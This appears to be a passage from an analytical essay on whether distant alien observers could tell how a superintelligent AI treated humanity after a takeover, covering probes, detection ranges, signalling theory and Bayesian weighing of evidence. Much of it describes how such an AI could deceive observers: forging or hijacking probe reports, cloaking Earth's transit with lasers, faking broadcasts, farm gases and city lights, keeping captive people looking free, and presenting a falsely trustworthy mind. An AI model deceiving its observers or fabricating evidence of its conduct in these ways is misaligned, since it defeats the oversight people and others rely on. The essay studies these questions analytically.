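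The Antarctic mosaic in The Planetary Society's *Galileo Encounters Earth* shows nothing smaller than 5 km. It seems to be the mosaic that NSSDC, NASA's space science archive, lists as taken from about 200,000 km. If so, the same camera could have shown details about 24 metres across from 960 km, ignoring blur from the spacecraft's motion. That would be enough to recognise a city, so cities did not appear in its images mainly because the camera was pointing elsewhere or was too far away. The resolution would still have been about 50 times too coarse to show a person.

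### A probe that waits

A probe that flies past a planet once observes only one day of its history. In 1960, the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed a probe that would stay near a star. He reasoned that a civilization could beam radio messages at a young planet for millions of years before anyone there built a receiver. It could instead station a probe at each promising star to listen for artificial radio signals. When the probe detected them, it would repeat them back to attract attention and start a conversation.

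A probe sent to judge an AI's conduct would be much like Bracewell's, except that it might stay silent instead of announcing itself. It could have arrived long ago. Vidal and colleagues cite estimates that a single civilization could explore the whole disc of the galaxy in 50 million to a billion years. Probes that built copies of themselves from local material would speed this up.

Vidal and colleagues calculated 4,500 galaxy crossings at a tenth of light speed, which amounts to one possible visit every million years. A probe left by the latest visitor might therefore have to last for hundreds of thousands of years, or repair or replace itself, to be working in 2035.

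Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 used similar models to argue that humans are alone, since probes should have reached Earth by now and nobody has seen any. Vidal and colleagues call this argument flawed because people have barely searched for probes. Zuckerman's limit of about 10,000 communicating civilizations has the same weakness, since he also based it on the apparent absence of probes.

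### Where it could hide

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, tried to put numbers on how little of the Solar System humans have searched. They assumed an uncrewed probe 1 to 10 metres across that made no effort to conceal itself. Suppose that a region is as likely as not to contain one. If a search fine enough to spot the probe covers a fraction $v$ of the region and finds nothing, the chance that the region is empty rises from one half to

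$$\frac{1}{2-v}.$$

The table applies this formula to their estimates. The last column shows the finest detail on Earth's surface that a probe in each place could see with a 10-metre mirror, ignoring blur from the air. The first row assumes a 400 km orbit, and the rows for Mars and the asteroids assume a fairly close approach.

| Place | Share searched by 2011 | Chance that it is empty | Finest detail visible on Earth |
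|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and its surroundings | 70–100% | At least 77% | 2 cm |
| Moon | Up to 50% | Up to 67% | 21 m |
| Mars | Up to 10% | Up to 53% | 3 km |
| Asteroid belt | 0.1% or less | About 50% | 14 km |
| Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune | 0.1% or less | About 50% | 330 km |

The percentages in the third column come mostly from the starting assumption. If each of the five places had an even chance of holding a probe before anybody looked, the chance of at least one probe among them would be 97%. If the starting chance were one in a thousand, every figure in the column would be at least 99.9%. The search figures are more useful because they show that humans have learned almost nothing about whether small probes exist beyond Mars. Even a good map can miss a probe, because a 10-metre satellite looks much like a boulder of the same size. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest looking for objects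 with an odd temperature or composition.

The table also shows that the safest hiding places have the worst views of Earth. A probe in the asteroid belt could not make out individual buildings. One in low orbit could watch people walking, but would be in the region humans monitor most closely. To get around this, a probe could hide its main body far away and scatter small cameras near Earth. Vidal and colleagues see no reason for visitors to stay outside the atmosphere, since a civilization that had travelled for millennia to reach a living planet would be unlikely to study only the lifeless parts of its system.

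### What a close look would settle

Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that a flyby with high-resolution images would be the most definitive way to confirm technology in any of their ten futures. Spacecraft orbiting the Moon and Mars already take pictures that show details about a metre across, but getting such a camera to another star is much harder. The tiny spacecraft that Breakthrough Starshot plans to push to Alpha Centauri with lasers might not be able to carry a good enough instrument.

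Learning how people are treated is much harder than confirming that they have technology, and a fast flyby allows very little time for it. At a tenth of light speed, a probe covers the distance from the Moon to Earth in 13 seconds. It might photograph a crowd, but it couldn't tell whether the people in it were free to leave. To learn that, a probe would have to slow down and stay, which takes far more energy.

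A probe that stays can also recover the content of broadcasts, which is easy from the Moon but takes an antenna the size of a continent from another star. If an analogue television station transmitted towards the Moon with an EIRP of a million watts, a 10-metre dish there would receive the signal at roughly 1,000 times the strength of the noise, which is enough for a watchable picture. Two stations 250 km apart on the same channel would interfere with each other, but the probe could separate their signals with antennas about 800 metres apart. Doing so from ten light-years away would require antennas farther apart than Earth and the Sun.

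A probe that had listened since the 1930s could have recorded decades of news, drama and argument, and probably learned several languages from them. It would know how people lived before any AI took over and, by 2035, which companies were building AI. This would help it work out who was responsible, which telescopes could hardly do. But cables and encryption would limit what it could learn from orbit, and after the takeover the AI would control the broadcasts. The probe could hear private conversations only if it had placed small microphones on the ground. With these, it could learn more about how people were treated than any telescope could, because it could hear what they told one another when they thought no one else was listening.

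### Already there, or sent on the news

A probe's value depends heavily on whether it arrives before or after the takeover. The table compares a probe already in the Solar System in 2035 with one that an observer launches after seeing the takeover. The second probe travels at a tenth of light speed, and both report home at light speed.

| Observer's distance (light-years) | Report from a probe already present | Later probe reaches Earth | Report from the later probe |
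|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2045 | 2145 | 2155 |
| 100 | 2135 | 3135 | 3235 |
| 1,300 | 3335 | 16,335 | 17,635 |

The probe already present can send far more detail than ordinary light carries, though the news arrives no sooner. The later probe arrives at least a century after the takeover and has to rely on what remains. It could still find a lot, because ruins and graves can last for thousands of years. Vidal and colleagues cite a study which concluded that traces of a civilization are unlikely to survive beyond about four million years. But that assumes natural erosion, and an AI that had dismantled the cities or the whole planet would leave much less. The later probe could also see how any surviving humans were living when it arrived, which might matter more to an observer deciding whether to trust the AI.

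The link home may be a serious bottleneck. Sheikh and colleagues suggest that the transmitter on NASA's Voyager spacecraft, with an EIRP of 1.32 million watts, is a useful guide to what an alien probe might carry. At ten light-years, its signal would deliver about $1.2\times10^{-29}$ watts to each square metre, while the Square Kilometre Array's noise is equivalent to $1.5\times10^{-26}$ watts per square metre per hertz. Information theory limits such a weak signal to about

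$$\frac{1.2\times10^{-29}}{1.5\times10^{-26}\times\ln 2} \approx 0.001\ \text{bits per second},$$

or roughly 100 bits a day. That is enough to answer all five questions briefly, but not to send a photograph of a street in any reasonable time. An observer that received only the answers would have to trust the probe's judgement. A civilization that can send probes between stars could presumably build a much better link, with a laser or a huge receiver, and a video feed of a million bits per second would take an improvement of nearly a billion times.

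### What a superintelligence could do about it

A probe that humans haven't noticed might not stay hidden from a superintelligence. An AI that mined the asteroid belt would search it in the process, and within decades it could have examined much of the Solar System in more detail than humans ever have. The threat of a hidden probe is therefore strongest around the time of the takeover, before the AI has had a chance to look. The probe may already have sent its first reports by the time the AI finds it, and the AI can't catch up with them.

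Destroying the probe could itself give the AI away. Suppose a probe reports home every year and has about a one in a million chance of breaking down each year. If the reports stop in the same year that an AI seizes power, an observer would have good reason to think the AI was responsible. The observer wouldn't know what had happened to the humans, but it might assume the worst. An AI that understood this would probably rather falsify the probe's reports than destroy it. It could feed the probe false broadcasts, or take control of it and write the reports itself. The observer could make forgery harder by hiding several probes that didn't store one another's locations, so that the AI would have to falsify the reports from all of them.

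A captured probe might also show the AI where its makers live, if only from the direction its antenna pointed. The AI would then know that someone was watching, and the reputation argument would concern a specific observer, but the AI would also know where to direct an attack.

### Whether someone is already watching

James_Miller and avturchin think that aliens on nearby stars probably already know Earth's situation and are likely observing it. One of their reasons is that Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so any society capable of harming humans has almost certainly noticed. They also suggest that hidden watchers could explain why humans have seen no aliens. They argue that such watchers would be unlikely to let Earth build an AI that might consume the galaxy.

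Atmospheric evidence supports much less than this. An observer that detected oxygen and methane a hundred million years ago would know that Earth had life but would have no reason to expect an AI in 2035. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* adds that if life is common, Earth's signs of it wouldn't stand out, so they might not attract a probe.

Human radio signals could attract a probe, but there has been little time for one to arrive. If the signals left Earth around 1935 and the probe arrives by 2035, the signals' outward trip and the probe's journey must together take no more than 100 years. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would therefore have to come from within about nine light-years. One arriving by then from farther away at that speed must have been sent for some other reason, such as a routine survey of every star or an interest in planets with life.

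Several people who commented on James_Miller and avturchin's post were sceptical too. One asked why a civilization 1,000 light-years away could passively gather enough data to draw its own conclusions about humans. Another doubted that an advanced civilization would bother to build the enormous receivers that the plan to signal Andromeda requires. A third argued that aliens can't be common, because otherwise they would already have filled the galaxies. One reply was that the absence of visible aliens is so strange that nobody should assign a tiny probability to any particular explanation of it. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility of hidden watchers, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

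Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu set aside the idea that aliens deliberately conceal themselves, because no search could test it. They also cite calculations suggesting that no single authority could enforce hiding across the whole galaxy. This objection is weaker against a single watcher, which could keep a few silent probes around one star without such an authority.

The AI would have one piece of evidence that humans lack, because it would know whether anyone had tried to stop it. Suppose that before the takeover it gives a 10% chance to watchers being present, and expects any watchers to intervene nine times out of ten. If it takes control and nothing happens, the chance that they exist falls to

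$$\frac{0.1\times0.1}{0.1\times0.1+0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

So the more confident the AI was that watchers would protect the galaxy, the more reassured it would be when none intervened. Any remaining watchers would have let the takeover happen, and the AI would have to guess whether they would ever respond.

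## Allowing for hiding and faking, and weighing the evidence

The distances and telescope sizes for radio, gases, lights and pictures all assume that nobody on Earth is trying to mislead the observer. A superintelligence that wanted a good reputation but didn't care about humans might well try to, by hiding evidence of what it had done or faking evidence of things it hadn't.

### Cancelling a transit with a laser

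*A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* (Kipping and Teachey, 2016) describes how a civilization could hide its planet from observers looking for transits. Earth blocks 84 millionths of the Sun's light during a transit, and a laser on Earth's night side, pointed at the observer, can replace that light. From another star, the laser and the Sun look like a single point, so the observer sees a star of constant brightness and no planet.

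This takes surprisingly little power, because the Sun shines in every direction and the laser in only one. If the laser has wavelength $\lambda$ and leaves through a mirror of width $D$, the peak power is the blocked share of sunlight, times the Sun's output, times $\lambda^2/2D^2$. For a 10-metre mirror and a wavelength of 600 nanometres, that is

$$8.4\times10^{-5} \times 3.83\times10^{26} \times \frac{(6\times10^{-7})^2}{2\times10^2} \approx 5.8\times10^{7}\ \text{watts},$$

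or 58 million watts. The observer's distance doesn't matter, since the laser and the Sun fade at the same rate. The laser has to run for at most about 13 hours a year, so a civilization could store up the energy at an average of 87 kilowatts, which is roughly what the solar panels on the International Space Station produce.

The peak power depends on what the laser has to hide and how the observer looks.

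| What the laser hides | Peak power |
|---|---|
| The whole transit, from a survey like NASA's Kepler telescope | 30 million W |
| The whole transit, at every wavelength | 250 million W |
| All signs of an atmosphere | 0.6 to 1 million W |
| Oxygen and ozone only | 160,000 W |

Kepler measured only the total brightness of each star over a broad band of mostly visible light, so a laser of one colour could fool an observer using it. An observer who takes spectra is harder to fool. Against the James Webb telescope's near-infrared spectrograph at its highest resolution, the array would need about 6,000 lasers of different wavelengths. Kipping and Teachey think hiding only the signs of life may work best, because the observer still sees a planet and has less reason to suspect anything.

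An AI that had killed everyone would have little reason to hide oxygen. It would have more reason to hide a change, such as the loss of ammonia from farms. Kipping and Teachey note that lasers could in principle imitate many kinds of atmosphere. A laser can only add light, so to fake the missing ammonia, the AI would brighten every wavelength except those that ammonia absorbs.

### Where the cloak fails

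To hide a transit, the AI has to know where the observer is, because the beam from a 10-metre mirror is only about 26 million km wide when it reaches a star 33 light-years away. That is less than a fifth of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Hiding from all 1,402 catalogued stars in the Earth transit zone would take about 120 million watts on average, which is well within human means. But the reputation argument relies on watchers the AI doesn't know about, and one at an outpost between those stars would still see an ordinary transit.

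An observer that the AI has found can protect itself by putting a second telescope elsewhere in its planetary system. The AI could widen the beam to cover both telescopes, but the power needed rises with the square of the beam's width. At 33 light-years, covering a region as wide as Earth's orbit would take about 8 billion watts. If the second telescope could be anywhere in a region a light-year across, the AI would need about 8 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than 40 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

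Other methods of finding planets don't depend on transits. Earth's gravity pulls the Sun back and forth at about 9 centimetres per second, and an observer who can measure this can detect the planet. Direct imaging also reveals the gases, because a laser can't remove the sunlight that Earth reflects. Kipping and Teachey conclude that their lasers may be more useful for attracting attention than for avoiding it, because they could give a transit a shape that nothing in nature could produce.

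The cloak also fails against anyone who was watching Earth's transits before the cloaking began. An observer at Wolf 359, who should be able to see the transits until about 2450, would notice if they stopped in the light that passed Earth in 2035, and their absence would be stranger than anything the AI might have wanted to hide.

### Faking a living population

Broadcasts would probably be the easiest thing to fake. The AI would control the transmitters and have a century of recordings to imitate, and software could reproduce the daily and weekly rhythms of human transmissions. An observer that could read the signals might check them against pictures of the ground, for example by looking for a crowded stadium when a football match is televised. An observer with only a radio telescope could not make this comparison.

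Faking the gases from farms would take more effort. Human activity releases about 60 million tonnes of ammonia a year, and the world's fertilizer factories make about three times that much. An AI could run a third of the factories and vent the ammonia into the air. At about 30 billion joules per tonne, this would take around 60 billion watts, or 0.3% of the power humanity uses now. An observer able to map the gas might notice that it came from factories instead of fields, or that it was released steadily instead of mostly in the growing season. The AI could avoid both signs by spreading the ammonia on fields in spring. It could even keep machines cultivating the land and throw away the harvest, so that the gases really came from farming even though no people were left.

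City lights are unreliable evidence even at close range. North Korea's government says that Kijŏng-dong, a village on its side of the Korean demilitarized zone, has a collective farm with 200 families. Outsiders widely believe that the brightly painted buildings are empty shells, because observers have reported lights on timers and painted-on windows. But in 2016 South Korean journalists filmed children going to school and laundry hanging from windows, and heard that farm workers come in for planting and harvest and then leave. The village dates from the 1950s, and people who look at it through binoculars still disagree about who lives there.

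An observer light-years away could not see timers or windows. To detect faked city lights, it would have to look for lights that behaved too regularly, and an AI with good records of real cities could add realistic irregularities.

| Fake | What could expose it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Altered transit | A second telescope outside the beam; direct imaging; transits seen before the takeover | More transits seen from the same place |
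| False broadcasts | Pictures that contradict them; a sudden change at the takeover | Daily and weekly cycles; observers in other directions |
| Farming gases | Gas from the wrong places or in the wrong season; pictures of abandoned fields | A measurement of the total amount; observers in other directions |
| Lights left on | Pictures of roads without traffic; lights that never vary | Agreement with radio signals, if the AI runs both |
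| People made to look content | A long record of people disappearing; hidden microphones | Closer views of faces; observers in other directions |

Observers in different directions can expose a trick that the AI aims at one of them, such as a laser or a narrow radio beam, but not false gases or lights, which look the same to all of them.

Comparing different kinds of evidence can expose a faker that is careless or has overlooked one of them. If radio traffic is heavy but ammonia has vanished from the atmosphere, the observer has a mismatch to explain. An AI that knows which kinds of evidence exist can make them agree, but each additional kind takes more work and sometimes requires the AI to carry out more of the activity it is faking.

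The AI can't alter light that left Earth before the takeover. That light shows the observer what ordinary human activity looks like, though the AI has the same information in far more detail. The light is mainly useful for revealing when faked signals replaced real ones. If people died within a few weeks, the AI would have to replace their signals just as quickly, and any gap would be suspicious. But a telescope that needs months for one measurement would average over a gap of a few weeks and might miss it.

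### The visit to Theresienstadt

People have staged good treatment before and deceived inspectors standing a few metres away. In June 1944 the German authorities let delegates from the International Red Cross and the Danish Red Cross visit Theresienstadt, a ghetto and camp in occupied Czechoslovakia where they held Jews from several countries. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt* reports that prisoners had to plant gardens, paint houses and rehearse cultural events before the visit, and that the SS deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz in three days in May to make the ghetto look less crowded.

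On 23 June the delegates saw a football match with a cheering crowd, a trial for theft and a children's opera. The prisoner the SS had cast as the town's mayor had a bruise under one eye. The delegates were still deceived, partly because they had expected to see people starving in the streets and armed police around the edge. According to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the Red Cross delegate Maurice Rossel claimed in his report that Theresienstadt was a final camp, from which people were not normally sent elsewhere. The deportations resumed and continued until October.

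A record of the trains would have helped the delegates far more than a better view of the prisoners' faces. An observer that had counted people in the streets and on the platforms for a year would have seen thousands leave in May and not come back, whatever it saw on the day of the visit.

The reason for the visit is even more relevant to the reputation argument. Danish leaders had pressed for it, and German officials had something to gain from looking humane because they wanted calm in Denmark and ball bearings from Sweden. They responded by staging a show, for which they deported thousands of people from the ghetto, probably to their deaths. One survivor later described that summer as "the best time we had in Terezín", so the pretence did bring some relief to those who remained. An AI that expected observers might likewise improve only what they could see.

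### When faking costs more than kindness

Signs of kindness are informative only if an AI that doesn't want to be kind would find it more expensive to fake them than to treat people well. Let $c$ be the share of its resources that good treatment takes, $f$ the share that faking takes, $d$ the chance that someone exposes the fake, and $L$ the share it can expect to lose if that happens. A selfish AI then does better to treat people well when

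$$c < f + dL.$$

In the illustrative figures from the start, $c$ is one billionth and $L$ is one ten-thousandth (a 1% chance of meeting anyone who matters, times 1% of its resources at stake). With these figures, even if faking takes no resources, a chance of exposure above one in 100,000 is enough to make kindness the better choice. This is probably the best answer to the objection that everything can be faked, because a patient AI may not be able to rule out a mistake or an unknown observer with that much confidence.

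But besides sunlight and land, $c$ includes the risk that free humans might build a rival AI. If the AI puts a one-in-a-million chance on losing everything that way, $c$ becomes 1,000 times as large, and the chance of exposure has to exceed 1% to justify good treatment. The AI could avoid that risk by keeping people alive under close control, which might look much like freedom from far away.

The energy figures also show which signs are worth checking. Leaving Earth its share of sunlight would mean giving up about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, while faking the ammonia would take around three million times less. The AI could therefore easily fool an observer that checked only for ammonia. If the observer also checked that plants were growing in sunlight across whole continents, the AI would have to leave the planet habitable. It would then have given up nearly all the power that kindness requires, and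 killing the people would save it very little, since feeding them takes only a tiny fraction of that power. These checks would not distinguish free people from captives, because both eat the same amount.

According to the handicap principle, a theory in biology, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of health because it is such a burden to carry. By the same reasoning, it may seem that kindness proves something only if it is a burden to the one who shows it. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the theory with 196 students in Budapest. Some players were secretly high quality and others low quality, and each could send a strong or a weak signal to a receiver, who decided whether to hand over a prize of 1,200 forints. The receiver did well only by giving the prize to high-quality players and refusing it to the others.

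In the version designed to produce honesty, switching from the weak signal to the strong one cost a high-quality player 200 forints and a low-quality player 1,500. A high-quality player could therefore make a net gain of 1,000 by sending the strong signal, while a low-quality player would lose 300. This difference affected honesty much more than the price honest players paid. Signals were still highly reliable when high-quality players received money for sending the strong one. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion mathematically for a broad class of signalling games, where honest signals can be free or even profitable.

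So the extra resources needed to fake sparing humans matter much more than how few are needed to actually spare them. The students knew the payoffs, but an alien observer would have to guess how easily a superintelligence on another planet could fake a civilization. If it guessed that faking was easy, it would give even a genuinely kind AI no credit for sparing humans.

### Inviting observers in

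A friend of one supporter of the reputation argument objected that people might be "nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras". The supporter saw that if faking is easy and checking is hard, an AI may decide to kill everyone and fabricate the evidence. Other AIs would expect this and stop asking for evidence, so no AI could earn a reputation. The supporter replied that an AI that really had preserved its creators would want to make this as easy to verify as possible, so it might welcome outside observers or build durable records. The supporter also admitted that this was one of the weaker parts of the argument.

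The reply has some force because an open invitation is harder to fake than a broadcast. An observer could choose when and where to visit, bring its own instruments and talk to people in private, none of which the delegates to Theresienstadt could really do. But the AI would first have to know whom to invite, and the visitors might take centuries to arrive. It would also have to let a stranger's machines into its home system, which even a kind AI might refuse to do.

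AIs might also inspect each other's minds to check that they are trustworthy, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If that is too hard, they also suggest, the AIs might redesign themselves so that others can understand them, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. An AI that could prove its honesty in this way wouldn't need living humans as evidence that it can be trusted.

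Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the other AI would care. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. Similarly, an AI could take everything humans have while respecting other AIs' property, and a trading partner would see no inconsistency to worry about.

The supporter answers that an AI takes a risk by opening its mind to a stranger, because it may reveal weaknesses that the stranger can exploit. A more advanced AI might also present a mind that looked trustworthy and keep its real aims somewhere else. Living humans provide evidence without either side having to open its mind. This argument seems right for a first meeting between AIs of unknown strength. It is less convincing for two AIs that can take their time, since they could begin with small exchanges and build the trusted third AI slowly.

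An AI that wants to show its mind to someone 100 light-years away has to send a copy, and the recipient can't tell whether the copy matches what is running on Earth. The recipient would also have to run or at least analyse code from an unknown sender, which is what James_Miller and avturchin want to warn aliens against. Inspection is therefore more plausible when the AIs meet in person. A faker's memories would then reveal the deception, unless it had erased them or sent a successor that never had them.

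### A worked example

An observer who can't rule out faking can still allow for it by using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if humans are treated well divided by its probability if they are treated badly. The observer multiplies its earlier odds that humans are treated well by this ratio to get its new odds. The probabilities in the rest of this example are invented.

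Suppose that an observer thinks good and bad treatment are equally likely. It then sees signs of a large, well-fed population, such as plenty of farming gases. These signs have a probability of 0.9 under good treatment and 0.6 under bad treatment, because many cruel or indifferent AIs would keep people fed. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.6} = \frac{3}{2},$$

so even odds become 3 to 2 in favour of good treatment.

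Now allow for faking. Under bad treatment, the signs would be missing in 40% of cases. If the AI fakes them in half of those, their probability under bad treatment rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.8} = \frac{9}{8}.$$

The observer now learns almost nothing from the observation, and would learn more from missing signs. The ratio for missing signs is 0.1/0.4, or 1 to 4, without faking and 0.1/0.2, or 1 to 2, with faking, which still shifts the odds more than 9 to 8 does.

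The observer can also learn from what the AI has failed to provide. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine a village museum that displays evidence for animals in a nearby forest. If there is no evidence for an animal, it may not have interested anyone. If there are dozens of blurry photographs and no sharp ones, the animal has clearly interested many people, and somebody should have taken a sharp photograph by now if it existed. Each new blurry photograph can then make the animal's existence less likely.

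They prove that this can happen even when every study is honest, provided that people see only the successes and are very unsure how many attempts there were. In their numerical example, weak studies succeed 20% of the time when a claim is true and 5% when it is false, while strong ones succeed 90% and 1% of the time. Each further weak success counts against the claim if the variance in the level of interest is more than about 3.5 times its mean. (The paper gives 3.7, because its calculation has 0.4 in one place where it should have 0.2.)

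An AI that keeps sending out pictures of happy people plainly cares what observers think, and it could probably offer something better. Suppose that a kind AI would invite inspection half the time and an unkind one only a tenth of the time. The absence of an invitation then has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, and the odds go from 9 to 8 in favour of good treatment to

$$\frac{9}{8} \times \frac{0.5}{0.9} = \frac{5}{8},$$

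or 8 to 5 against it. This applies only if the AI has had a realistic chance to invite the observer. If it doesn't know the observer exists, its silence means much less.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios for several kinds of evidence overstates their combined strength if they could all be misleading for the same reason. Ammonia, methane and nitrous oxide at 3 to 2 each would give odds of 27 to 8. But all three gases come from farming, and all three would be misleading if machines were cultivating the land for nobody, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them.

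Faking makes pieces of evidence depend on each other even when their physical causes are separate. *A defense of Columbo (2010)* uses a witness who reports the colour of a ball drawn from a box but lies whenever a die shows six. The possibility of a lie reduces the value of one report from about 13 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. No report from this witness could be worth more than 5 to 1, however conclusive the fact it described. According to the essay, many independent weak pieces of evidence can withstand such doubts better than one very strong piece. That holds only if each witness decides independently whether to lie. When one AI controls the transmitters, the factories and the street lights, a single decision to lie affects the evidence from all of them.

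Suppose half of unkind AIs fake everything the observer can see. Each sign still has a probability of 0.8 under bad treatment, but the signs are no longer independent. The chance of seeing all of $n$ signs is $0.9^n$ under good treatment and $0.5 + 0.5\times0.6^n$ under bad treatment. The table shows the resulting odds in favour of good treatment, starting from even odds.

| Signs seen, with none missing | If nobody fakes | Faking, with ratios wrongly multiplied | Faking, calculated correctly |
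|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 58 | 3.2 | 0.69 |

An observer who sees all ten signs of good treatment should think bad treatment more likely than good. A kind AI would show all ten only 35% of the time, because at least one is usually missing, while a faker would always show all ten.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find the same effect in police line-ups. In the experimental data they use, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% certain. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in guilt peaks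 at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues see a similar idea in the ancient Jewish rule that a court had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty.

A clever faker would know this too and leave out a sign now and then. If half of unkind AIs imitated the natural pattern perfectly, the odds that an AI is kind would approach 2 to 1 as signs accumulated, but never pass it. If only 1% did so, the limit would be 100 to 1. To pass the limit, the observer needs evidence that the AI can't control, such as a report from a probe it has never found, rather than more broadcasts. If half of unkind AIs were faking, one such sign with the original ratio of 3 to 2 would raise the odds from about 2 to 1 to about 3 to 1.
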